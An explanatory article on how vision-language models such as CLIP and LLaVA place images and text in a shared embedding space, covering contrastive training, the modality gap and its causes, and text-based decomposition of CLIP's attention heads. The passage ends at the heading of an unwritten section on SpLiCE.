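# How images and text share a representation space in vision-language models: methods of analysis and what they find

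## How a model puts images and text in one space

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Some pick the caption that fits a photograph, and others answer a typed question about one. Pixels and words have no common unit, so the model first converts both into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector a model computes for an image, a text or a piece of either is called an *embedding*. An input's *modality* is its type, here image or text. When the embeddings for both modalities have the same length, a program can compare an image with a sentence by arithmetic, or run both through the same layers.

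Most analysis so far concerns two designs. A *dual encoder* has one network for images and one for text, and its training gives matching pairs similar embeddings. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is the original. An *adapter-based vision-language model* feeds image vectors into a language model alongside the words of an instruction. LLaVA, from 2023, set the pattern for this design. The two training procedures enforce quite different things, although people say that images and text "share a space" in both designs.

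### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A single number in an embedding usually means little by itself. The information lies in where a vector points relative to other vectors from the same model, and the standard measure of that is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it leaves a result that depends only on direction. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two opposite ones have −1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If a model has already scaled its embeddings to length 1, the sum of products is the cosine.

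Interpreting a cosine requires a baseline. In a space of 512 dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between a photo and a caption can therefore indicate a strong match, even though the angle between them is over 72 degrees.

### The dual encoder and the contrastive loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise everyday object classes three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. The simpler system learned four times more efficiently when word prediction was replaced with the easier task of matching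 whole captions to images, and CLIP uses that task.

The image encoder turns an image into a vector. The text encoder is a transformer, and its top-layer vector at the final token represents the text. One learned matrix per encoder then maps these vectors to the same number of dimensions, and the model scales the results to length 1 to produce the embeddings. The two encoders run independently, and the model compares an image with a text only at the end, by taking the cosine of their embeddings.

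Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs, with *N* = 32,768. Every image in the batch has a cosine with every text, which fills a table of *N* × *N* numbers, and only the *N* cells on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The contrastive loss is low when the diagonal stands out. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the half of it that goes from images to texts as

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

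*x<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of image *i* and *y<sub>j</sub>* that of text *j*, so *x<sub>i</sub>* · *y<sub>j</sub>* is their cosine. Dividing by the temperature τ spreads out the cosines to give scores, or logits. The exponential makes each score positive and magnifies differences. The fraction is the true caption's share of the total, which can be read as the probability the model assigns to that caption. Its negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The sum and the 1/*N* average this over the images in the batch. The other half of the loss swaps the roles, scoring each text against all *N* images, with its own image as the correct match. The full loss is the mean of the two halves.

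The temperature controls how strongly a difference in cosine affects the probability given to each caption. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier (1 divided by the temperature) at 100 because larger values made training unstable. It ended at that cap, a temperature of 0.01. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a wrong one. At temperature 0.01 the logits are 30 and 20, so the true caption's probability is e³⁰/(e³⁰ + e²⁰) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), about 99.995%, and the loss on this example is about 0.00005. At the starting temperature, the true caption's probability would be only 81%.

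The same gap gives the true caption a much smaller share in a full batch. If all 32,767 wrong captions scored 0.20, their small shares would add up and leave the true caption with about 40%. If they scored 0.10, its share would be back above 99.99%. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing wrong captions further from the image long after the right one ranks first.

The loss depends on how much closer a photo is to its own caption than to the wrong ones, not on how close the matching pair is in itself. Adding 0.6 to every cosine in the example would raise the match to 0.90 and the wrong caption to 0.80 but leave the loss unchanged, because the added amount cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. A photo and its caption can therefore stay 72 degrees apart if everything else is farther away. Liang and colleagues found something like this in CLIP, whose images and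 texts lie in two separate regions of the space, and named the separation the modality gap.

### Meanings as directions

CLIP is useful because it can classify images at test time by comparing them with text. A user embeds the class names, or short descriptions of the classes, with the text encoder, then assigns each image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

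A linear classifier has a list of weights for each class and scores an input by its dot product with each list. CLIP uses text embeddings as these weights. The embedding of "surfboard" acts as a direction in the space, and how far a picture's embedding extends in that direction measures how surfboard-like the picture is.

Much of the later analysis generalises from this. It treats a *concept* as a direction that goes with some meaning, and an embedding as a sum of a few such directions, each with its own weight:

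$$x\approx a_1d_1+a_2d_2+\dots+a_Kd_K,\qquad \text{most } a_k=0$$

The directions *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>K</sub>* are together called a *dictionary*, and each direction is called an *atom*. To use invented weights, a picture of a red surfboard on sand might be written as 0.6 of a "surfboard" atom, 0.4 of "red" and 0.3 of "beach", plus a remainder the dictionary doesn't capture. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionary learning as a way to split a model's internal vectors into interpretable directions. The most common tool for this today is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns the atoms from data.

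CLIP's success at classifying images by class name is decent evidence that some meanings behave like directions in the space, but weaker evidence that an embedding is a sum of such directions. A direction that separates surfboards from other things may work partly by detecting sand and sea in the background. A different dictionary may also reconstruct the same embedding about as well from different atoms, as the dictionary's directions are called. An atom's label is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test.

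### From image patches to words in a language model

CLIP can rank sentences by how well they match an image, but it cannot generate text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an existing chat model. Earlier groups had joined vision encoders to language models through small trained connecting modules. LLaVA added training on instructions about images, and its simple connecting module made it easy to copy.

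The model first divides the image into a grid of patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The vision encoder, a transformer, turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it. LLaVA keeps these patch vectors and discards the single summary vector that CLIP would compare with a caption. This affects any claim about what LLaVA inherits from CLIP, because CLIP's contrastive loss was computed only from the summary vector.

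Next comes the *projector*, a small trained network that maps each patch vector to the size of the language model's word embeddings. In LLaVA it is one matrix *W*:

$$H_v = W\cdot Z_v$$

where *Z<sub>v</sub>* holds the patch vectors and *H<sub>v</sub>* the results. Each result is a *visual token*: one projected patch that occupies a place in the language model's input as though it were a word. The instruction meanwhile goes the ordinary way, with each of its tokens (words or pieces of words) looked up in the model's embedding table. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the joined input as [p₁, …, p<sub>m</sub>, e₁, …, e<sub>n</sub>], the visual tokens first and the text tokens after them. From there on the language model applies the same layers to both.

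Those layers exchange information between positions through attention, a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. In a language model, attention is normally causal, meaning that each position uses only itself and earlier positions. A text token can therefore attend to every visual token before it, which is how information from the image reaches the answer. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of visual representations for robot control, notes that when the image comes first, the language model's vectors at the image positions do not depend on the instruction. A question after the image, such as "What colour is the car?", can change what the text positions take from the image, but not how the model processes the visual tokens. LLaVA's training put the image before or after the first question at random, so interpreting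 any result about visual tokens requires checking the order first.

The model learns to predict each token of the answer from the image, the instruction and the answer so far. Training raises the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only *W*, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they kept the vision encoder frozen and trained *W* and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. Text-only GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote these examples from image captions and object coordinates.

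This loss trains the projector only to make the right answer more likely. It has no term that applies directly to the visual tokens, so it never compares a patch of grass with the word "grass". A visual token may therefore land anywhere in the input space that the language model can use, near a matching word or far from all words.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained only a projector, with about 50 million parameters, between a frozen vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. The system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions about images, compared with 42.3% for the same model without the images. On tasks that involve several images, the gain was only 1.8 points, though the training data contained only single images. Since GLM-5.2's weights did not change, it must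 already have been able to use suitably placed vectors from images. LLaVA's second training stage also changes the language model, so performance alone cannot show whether the projector or the language model adapted to the other.

The same experiment gives a sense of how much the coordinates of the embedding space differ between language models. Lee and colleagues tried to transfer a projector from one language model to another by fitting the best linear map, plus a constant shift, between their word embeddings. For transfers from Kimi to models of the Qwen3 family, the map left 77 to 89% of the squared error unexplained, even though the models have tens of thousands of tokens in common.

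### What current open models use

Dual encoders are now used mainly as components of the adapter design. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-ranked combinations of vision encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2, a recent dual encoder. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical system, in which a SigLIP 2 encoder feeds a two-layer projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token. Training first updates only the projector, then the whole model. Qwen3-VL also adds visual features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the input layer does not contain all the image information the model receives. Its successor, Qwen3.5, dropped these additions, according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026).

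Other open models depart further from LLaVA. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a 401-million-parameter vision encoder that its developers trained from scratch together with the language model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) replaces the projector with a separate tokenizer that turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 discrete codes, which extend the vocabulary like new words. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes frozen vision encoders for most sizes of Google's model, but the 12-billion-parameter version instead uses a single matrix to map raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels straight into the language model. For search, *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) takes joint embeddings from the last token of one vision-language model that reads both images and text, whereas CLIP uses two separate networks.

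The evidence is mixed on whether an image encoder needs earlier training with text. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) calls language alignment in the encoder a prerequisite for efficient training, after an encoder that had it beat DINOv3, which learned from images alone. But in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained all parts of their models themselves on common data and found that, at equal total compute, an encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well as pretrained ones. Leaving the encoder out hurt visual question answering, even when the language model got the same number of extra parameters. Earlier training with text plausibly matters most when little else in the model can adapt. Krojer and colleagues trained only projectors and froze everything else. The resulting captions, scored by a judge model, averaged 6.8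 out of 10 for CLIP and SigLIP encoders and 4.4 for DINOv2, another encoder trained without text.

The layers at which to look for a shared space also depend on whether the model has a separate image encoder. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, averaged the image vectors at each layer and trained a linear classifier to tell which of 31 concepts the picture showed. At the language model's input, the classifier was right 94.2% of the time for Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, and 8.4% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which does not. Guessing would give about 3%. In Gemma, the language model's early layers do the encoding instead, and the classifier's accuracy reached 95.5% by layer 21.

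### Four meanings of "shared"

A claim that images and text share a space can mean at least four things.

- **Same coordinates.** The vectors of both modalities lie in the same region, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" land in nearly the same place. Having the same number of dimensions is the minimum, and every design guarantees that much.
- **Same directions for the same meanings.** Whatever step leads from "cat" to "dog" among the text vectors also leads from cat pictures to dog pictures, wherever the two groups lie.
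- **Same neighbours.** The texts closest to a picture are the ones that fit it. This is what the contrastive loss trains.
- **Interchangeable effects.** Put the picture's vector where the word's vector was, and the rest of the model produces the same output.

A three-dimensional example shows that images and text can share a space in some senses but not in others. Suppose the words "cat" and "dog" have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their pictures have (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). The step from cat to dog is the same in both modalities. Of the two words, "cat" is closer to the cat picture, with a cosine of 0.32 against 0 for "dog". But the pictures are far from the words, and the nearest vector to the cat picture is the dog picture, at 0.90. The cat picture and the word "cat" are interchangeable if the next layer uses only the first two numbers, but if it uses the third, swapping them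 may change the output completely.

Real models show the same split. In GLM-5.2 with its added projector, Lee and colleagues measured the cosine between the average image token and the average text token. It was 0.02 where the tokens enter the model, 0.46 twelve layers later, and 0.91 at layer 77, near the end of the network. By the test of common coordinates, the two modalities start far apart and end close together. But the projector's output already contained the information needed to tell patches of an object from background. Given one of each, a linear classifier applied to that output scored the object patch higher 96% of the time, and all 78 layers of the language model together added at most three points. The late cosine of 0.91 also does not prove that the modalities share meaning, since two averages can point the same way merely because every vector at that depth has a large component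 in common. And a trained classifier can find information that the model itself never uses, so the fourth kind of sharing remains an open question until someone swaps the vectors and observes the output.

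## Why image and text embeddings stay apart in CLIP

In 2022, Liang and colleagues described a modality gap in CLIP, with images in one region of the space and texts in another. They found the same separation in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap and whether it does any harm.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

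$$\|\Delta\|=\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\|$$

Since the embeddings have length 1, this distance lies between 0 and 2. For CLIP it was 0.82 on 5,000 pairs from MS COCO, a collection of photos with human-written captions.

The distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding can be zero even when matching pairs are far apart, because shuffling the captions among the photos would not change either mean. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also makes this point. Even a distance of 0.1 is large if each modality occupies only a tiny part of the sphere. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a relative measure, which divides the average distance between matching pairs by the sum of that distance and the typical distances within each modality. Other researchers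 train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can only guess, and 100% means that the two groups are fully separate.

### Two cones before training begins

Liang and colleagues traced the gap back to the untrained network. In CLIP's trained encoders, the average cosine similarity is 0.47 between two random images and 0.51 between two random texts. Random directions in such a space would average about zero, so each encoder's embeddings occupy only a narrow cone. The cone is even narrower in untrained networks. An image network with random weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the cone remained when the input was pure noise.

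The cone comes from the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so no two of its output vectors can point in opposing directions. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer followed by ReLU very probably raises the cosine between two vectors of similar length, so the cone narrows with depth. Simple networks without nonlinear functions showed hardly any narrowing.

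A network's random initial weights determine the direction of the cone its embeddings occupy. When Liang and colleagues initialised one network 25 times and gave it the same data each time, they got 25 separate cones. A dual encoder contains two networks with different random weights, so its image and text embeddings are already apart before training.

### Shifting the modalities together

Training could in principle pull the cones together. To find out why it doesn't, Liang and colleagues took CLIP's finished embeddings and moved them by hand:

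$$x_i'=\frac{x_i-\lambda\Delta}{\|x_i-\lambda\Delta\|},\qquad y_i'=\frac{y_i+\lambda\Delta}{\|y_i+\lambda\Delta\|}$$

Here Δ is the vector from the text mean to the image mean, and λ sets the size of the shift. The division restores each embedding to length 1. As λ varied, the contrastive loss at CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, this rise faded, and closing the gap lowered the loss.

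The experiment therefore shows that CLIP is at a minimum along this one line. Because the shift moves every image embedding by the same vector, a better arrangement could still exist in which each pair moves separately.

They also measured accuracy at different gap sizes. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects, a larger gap raised it from 90.1% to 90.8%. These results use the best gap size for each task, and the original gap was among the options, so the reported accuracy could not be lower than the original. Gains of less than a percentage point are therefore weak evidence that a smaller or larger gap helps.

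### What opens the gap during training

The starting cones explain only part of the gap. Liang and colleagues trained one model from ordinary random weights and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated onto the image embeddings. During training, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one. They attributed the effect of training to a low temperature combined with mismatched pairs, in which the image lies closer to some other caption than to its own. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, moving the modalities together raised the loss only if some pairs were mismatched and the temperature was low.

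Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, tried to remove every suspected cause at once. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same 2,048 images, and moved the two sets of embeddings together before training. The loss fell to zero, but after training a linear classifier could separate the two encoders' outputs perfectly. They concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap by itself whenever it trains two encoders. However, the distance between the means of the two sets had grown only from 0.00 to 0.06, far below CLIP's 0.82. In hundreds of dimensions, a tiny but consistent offset is enough for perfect classification.

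The number of dimensions had a much larger effect on the gap. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO with smaller embeddings, the gap was 0.10 in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128. Training closed the gap in three dimensions. They attribute this to embeddings spreading over only a small part of a high-dimensional sphere, which leaves room for the modalities to stay apart.

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the separation mainly to the data. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out most of what the photo shows, and the image encoder gets no information about which details the caption will mention. This limits how closely the embeddings of a matching pair can align. Once training reaches that limit, it can lower the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because the loss compares images only with texts, this also pushes the two modalities apart.

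Schrodi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, stroke thickness and other attributes. The captions always named the digit, but varied in how many of the attributes they named. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the final gap, and with complete captions training closed even a large initial gap. Models trained on 12 million image-text pairs from the web followed the same pattern when captions were cut to a half or a quarter. The researchers also reran the experiment with two image encoders, this time starting both from the same weights. The gap again reached 0.06 with identical images, but it reached 0.27 when they randomly cropped one copy half of the time.

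*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, July 2026) explains why temperature matters so much. Mager and colleagues trained two image encoders from identical weights on differently rotated, cropped and noisy views of the same digits, at 14 temperatures. The distance between the two encoders' mean embeddings was 0.75 at a temperature of 0.01, fell to 0.07 at 0.09, and stayed about there at all higher temperatures.

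Their argument starts from the fact that a real model always ranks some pairs wrongly. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.20 with its own caption and 0.30 with a wrong one. At temperature 0.01, the loss on this comparison is about 10. If the model shrinks the difference from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss drops to 1.3, although the ranking is still wrong. The same shrinkage applied to a correctly ranked comparison with a 0.10 margin raises its loss from almost zero to 0.31. Shrinking all the differences therefore lowers the average loss once more than about 3.5% of such comparisons are wrong. At temperature 1, the loss on the wrong ranking is only 0.74, and the shrinkage lowers it by less than 0.05.

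A model can express uncertainty about which caption matches an image by making the image's similarity scores with different captions more alike, and a gap between the modalities is one way to do this. Embeddings have a fixed length, so the more of it separates images from text, the less is left to distinguish one caption from another. An experiment by Schrodi and colleagues fits this explanation well. They took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which make the right match less certain. The gap widened considerably more when they froze the temperature, so that the model could not use it to express the added uncertainty, than when the temperature could change.

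These explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. The starting cones make the gap larger but are not necessary for it. Incomplete captions make ranking errors unavoidable, a low temperature increases the loss from those errors, and training can then move the embeddings of two encoders with separate weights apart. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes the gap to the contrastive objective rather than to initialisation. Mager and colleagues' digit experiment does not rule out unequal information as a cause, because two differently cropped and rotated views don't contain the same information either. The gap of 0.06 that appears with identical images and zero loss needs another explanation, but it is a small part of the total.

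### Why a gap need not hurt retrieval

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show that if the embeddings begin as two tight, distant clusters, training leaves a constant offset between the modalities, at right angles to the directions that distinguish one pair from another. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from every image in proportion to the text's probability given that image. For texts on the side of their cluster nearer the images, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so the push outweighs the pull and the texts move away from the images. Texts on the far side move towards the images. This flattens each cluster along the line between the two. Once the clusters are flat, push and pull cancel along that line, provided that each text's probabilities add up to 1 across the images. Training then aligns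 the pairs only in the remaining directions, so the offset stays.

An offset of this kind has no effect on which caption ranks first. Write each embedding as a shared part, which carries the meaning, plus an offset that is the same for every member of a modality:

$$x=s_x+m_I,\qquad y=s_y+m_T$$

If the offsets are orthogonal to all the shared parts, the cross terms vanish:

$$x\cdot y=s_x\cdot s_y+m_I\cdot m_T$$

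The last term is the same for every caption, so the ranking depends only on the shared parts.

In the following example, each vector has length 1. Its first two numbers are the shared part, and the third is the offset, which is +0.6 for images and −0.6 for texts.

| Item | Vector | Cosine with the dog photo | Cosine after moving captions to +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | – | – |
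| Caption "a dog on grass" | (0.64, 0.48, −0.6) | 0.152 | 0.872 |
| Caption "a parked car" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Car photo | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings raises both captions' cosine similarity to the image by 0.72. The dog caption's similarity stays 0.512 higher than the other caption's, so the contrastive loss doesn't change.

Schrodi and colleagues computed a direction for each attribute and object from CLIP's text embeddings and a matching direction from its image embeddings. Shifting the text directions by the gap vector raised their average cosine similarity to the image directions from 0.39 to 0.86. The shift barely changed accuracy at naming attributes, which went from 19.74% to 19.70%.

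### When the ranking argument fails

The table also shows how the gap can cause a ranking error. If a search engine ranks captions and photos together by their similarity to the dog photo, the car photo (0.36) ranks above the dog caption (0.152). In a mixed list, the offset no longer adds the same amount to every score. It adds more to the scores of items that share the query's modality.

In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms search by replacing a growing share of a collection's text documents with screenshots of the same text. If the embedding space ignored modality, the results would stay the same throughout. CLIP's score for its top ten results, where 1 is perfect, was 0.22 with only text and 0.36 with only screenshots. With 99% screenshots it fell to 0.02, because the few remaining text documents ranked at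 the top whether or not they were relevant. Li and colleagues closely reproduced how the score changed with the share of screenshots by giving every screenshot a similarity of zero, which supports this explanation.

Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings largely flattened the curve. On a benchmark that mixed texts, images and documents containing both, it raised the average scores of five CLIP-type models by 9 to 26 points. Some methods for describing an image embedding in words begin with the same subtraction. Deleting dictionary atoms that activate on only one modality also narrows the gap.

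Li and colleagues represented documents containing both a picture and text by a weighted average of the two embeddings. In unmodified CLIP, this average typically performed no better than the picture or text embedding alone. After the subtraction, it performed better than either one.

Even in ordinary caption retrieval, the argument holds only if the offset is orthogonal to the differences between captions. Moving an image by a vector *v* adds *v* · *y* to its score with caption *y*, and this amount is the same for all captions only if they do not vary along *v*. In real models they vary a little. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of CLIP's embedding dimensions were enough to separate the modalities perfectly, but these dimensions also varied strongly within one modality. As they set such dimensions to zero one after another, the gap narrowed, while performance first dropped sharply and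 then only partly recovered.

A gap can also make rankings less stable. A flat boundary separates the embeddings closest to one caption from those closest to another. Noise in the caption embeddings tilts this boundary, which moves it more at points farther from the captions, so a wider gap makes an image more likely to change class. Chowers and colleagues removed the parts of the gap vector that lay along the directions in which captions vary, then shifted the caption embeddings by the remainder. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same, as the argument predicts, while predictions became more stable under random noise and coarse rounding of the embeddings. The shift also improved accuracy on a question-answering test with reworded answers. Robustness to wording matters in practice because changing only the words around a class name can lower some models' accuracy by more than six points.

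### Does closing the gap improve performance?

The evidence so far gives no reason to expect that shifting the embeddings to change the gap will generally improve performance. Chowers and colleagues repeated plain-shift experiments on several models and found inconsistent effects. Some tasks did best with a slightly larger gap, others with the original one. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 trained models and found that larger gaps went with slightly better performance, mainly because bigger models tend to have both. Among models trained on the same data, the correlation was negative in seven of ten cases by their relative measure, but most of these results were not statistically significant. They also found that classes have different neighbours among the images than among the texts, which no uniform shift can correct. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) connects such failures to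 hubness, the tendency of a few points to be the nearest neighbours of many others.

Changing the training gives more varied results. Fahim and colleagues added terms to the loss that spread embeddings out and pull matching pairs together. In 128 dimensions, this cut the gap between image and text embeddings from 0.66 to 0.08. Retrieval performance stayed about the same, and average accuracy on five image-classification datasets improved. Mager and colleagues tried the same terms when fine-tuning CLIP on MS COCO. They also tried a high temperature and their own method, which mixes the modalities so that some of the wrong matches for a photo are other photos. If the two modalities then move apart, those photos become closer to the original photo than its true caption is, and the loss rises.

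| Fine-tuning method | Gap | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra terms from Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% mixing | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% mixing | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The worst model has the smallest gap. Two methods reached the same gap of 0.12, yet their ImageNet accuracies differ by more than ten points, so the size of the gap does not determine accuracy. Light mixing helped, but that model also started from a temperature of 0.02 instead of 0.01, which may explain some of the gain. The extra terms hurt here but helped in experiments by Fahim and colleagues. One possible reason is that they had replaced CLIP's last layer with a smaller, random one, so their standard model had lost more of its original training and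 had more to regain.

Results from September 2026 also distinguish the gap from accuracy. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders on 12 million pairs. For all but the largest image encoder, performance on tasks without task-specific training rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. With an 86-million-parameter image encoder, for example, the average score fell from 38.4% with a 37-million-parameter text encoder to 37.6% with a 145-million-parameter one.

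The gap, by contrast, shrank fairly steadily as either encoder grew, apart from a small rise when the two largest image encoders were paired with the largest text encoders. So performance declined in models whose gap was still narrowing, but not in those with the largest image encoder, whose gap widened slightly with the largest text encoders. Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting by the text encoder. As that encoder grew, matching pairs moved further apart even while the image and text means generally moved closer together, and the distance between means doesn't measure this change. The distance between matching pairs, together with how evenly the images spread over the sphere, predicted performance much better than the gap did. Measured on MS COCO, these two quantities explained 81% of the variation in performance between models when Char and colleagues predicted each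 model's performance from the others.

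## Describing an image embedding in words

CLIP's text encoder places words in the same space as images, so any list of words provides directions for describing an image embedding. The simplest description ranks the words by their cosine similarity to the embedding, but this scores each word separately. For a photo of an orange, "orange", "oranges" and "fresh orange" might all rank near the top, and the ranking would not show how much of the embedding they explain together. TextSpan instead splits the embedding by the parts of the network that produced it and finds phrases for each part, while SpLiCE rebuilds the whole embedding as a weighted sum of words.

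### Naming attention heads with TextSpan

A vision transformer builds its output by addition. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and a final matrix turns that total into CLIP's image embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split the embedding into contributions. Applying the final matrix to each layer's vector separately gives vectors that add up to the embedding. The attention layers split further, because each contains several *attention heads* that take separate weighted averages over the image patches. Their total contribution is

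$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}$$

where *c<sub>i,l,h</sub>* is what patch *i* contributes through head *h* of layer *l*. Each of these vectors lies in the space that CLIP shares with text, so its dot product with a phrase's embedding measures how far it points towards that phrase. Adding over the patches gives one vector per head, and adding over the layers and heads gives one vector per patch.

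To find out which layers' direct contributions to the embedding matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced contributions with their averages over many images, which removes whatever is specific to one image. In ViT-L, a version of CLIP that scores 75.3% on ImageNet, doing this for all the non-attention layers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Doing it for every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. The early layers still matter as input to later ones, but most of what goes directly into the embedding comes from the 64 heads in the last four attention layers.

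TextSpan then searches for phrases that describe each head:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images, and embed a pool of 3,498 short descriptions.
2. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and pick the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract the component along the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the descriptions.
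4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The subtraction stops the method from picking a near-synonym of the first phrase in the next round. For some heads, the first few phrases share an obvious theme, which the researchers named by hand.

| Role | First phrases found |
|---|---|
| Shapes | A semicircular arch; An isosceles triangle; An oval |
| Places | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Alberta, Canada |
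| Counting | Image with six subjects; Image with four people |
| Letters | A photo with the letter V; A photo with the letter F |
| No clear role | A bowl; A bottle; Nostalgic pathways |

A head without a theme may have no single role, or may have one only in combination with other heads. The pool may also lack the right phrases to describe it.

The vectors for single patches can be used to check whether text directions correspond to what is in the picture. Gandelsman and colleagues took the dot product of each patch's vector with the text embedding of the object's name, and marked patches above a threshold as object. On 4,276 ImageNet images with known outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods. In one head that specialises in places, patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France".

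A stronger test is whether a head's label predicts the effect of removing the head. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photos of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify birds on the wrong background, so the background is a spurious cue. Gandelsman and colleagues took every head they had labelled as location-related and replaced its output with its average. In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy for birds on their usual backgrounds changed by at most one percentage point.

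As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The best random trial raised ViT-L's accuracy on its worst group to 57.7%, so part of the gain did not depend on the labels. Removing the labelled heads did better than the best random trial by 15 points in ViT-L, but by only 5 points in a smaller model and 6 in a larger one. In those two models, accuracy on waterbirds over water also fell by 5.6 and 7.5 points. The labels therefore identify heads that matter for the background, though less well in the other two models than in ViT-L.

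Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 phrases, and ViT-L still scored 72.8% on ImageNet. This score alone is weak evidence that the phrases are well chosen, because each head in ViT-L has an internal width of 64, which confines its contributions to about that many dimensions. Almost any 60 directions within them would preserve most of the information. Stronger evidence is that the phrases gave higher accuracy than random vectors or common English words at every list length from 10 to 60.

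*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended TextSpan to six CLIP models. Given five hand-labelled heads as examples, ChatGPT labelled the rest. This removes most of the manual work, but the labels still depend on the original pool of phrases.

### Rebuilding one image from a few words with SpLiCE

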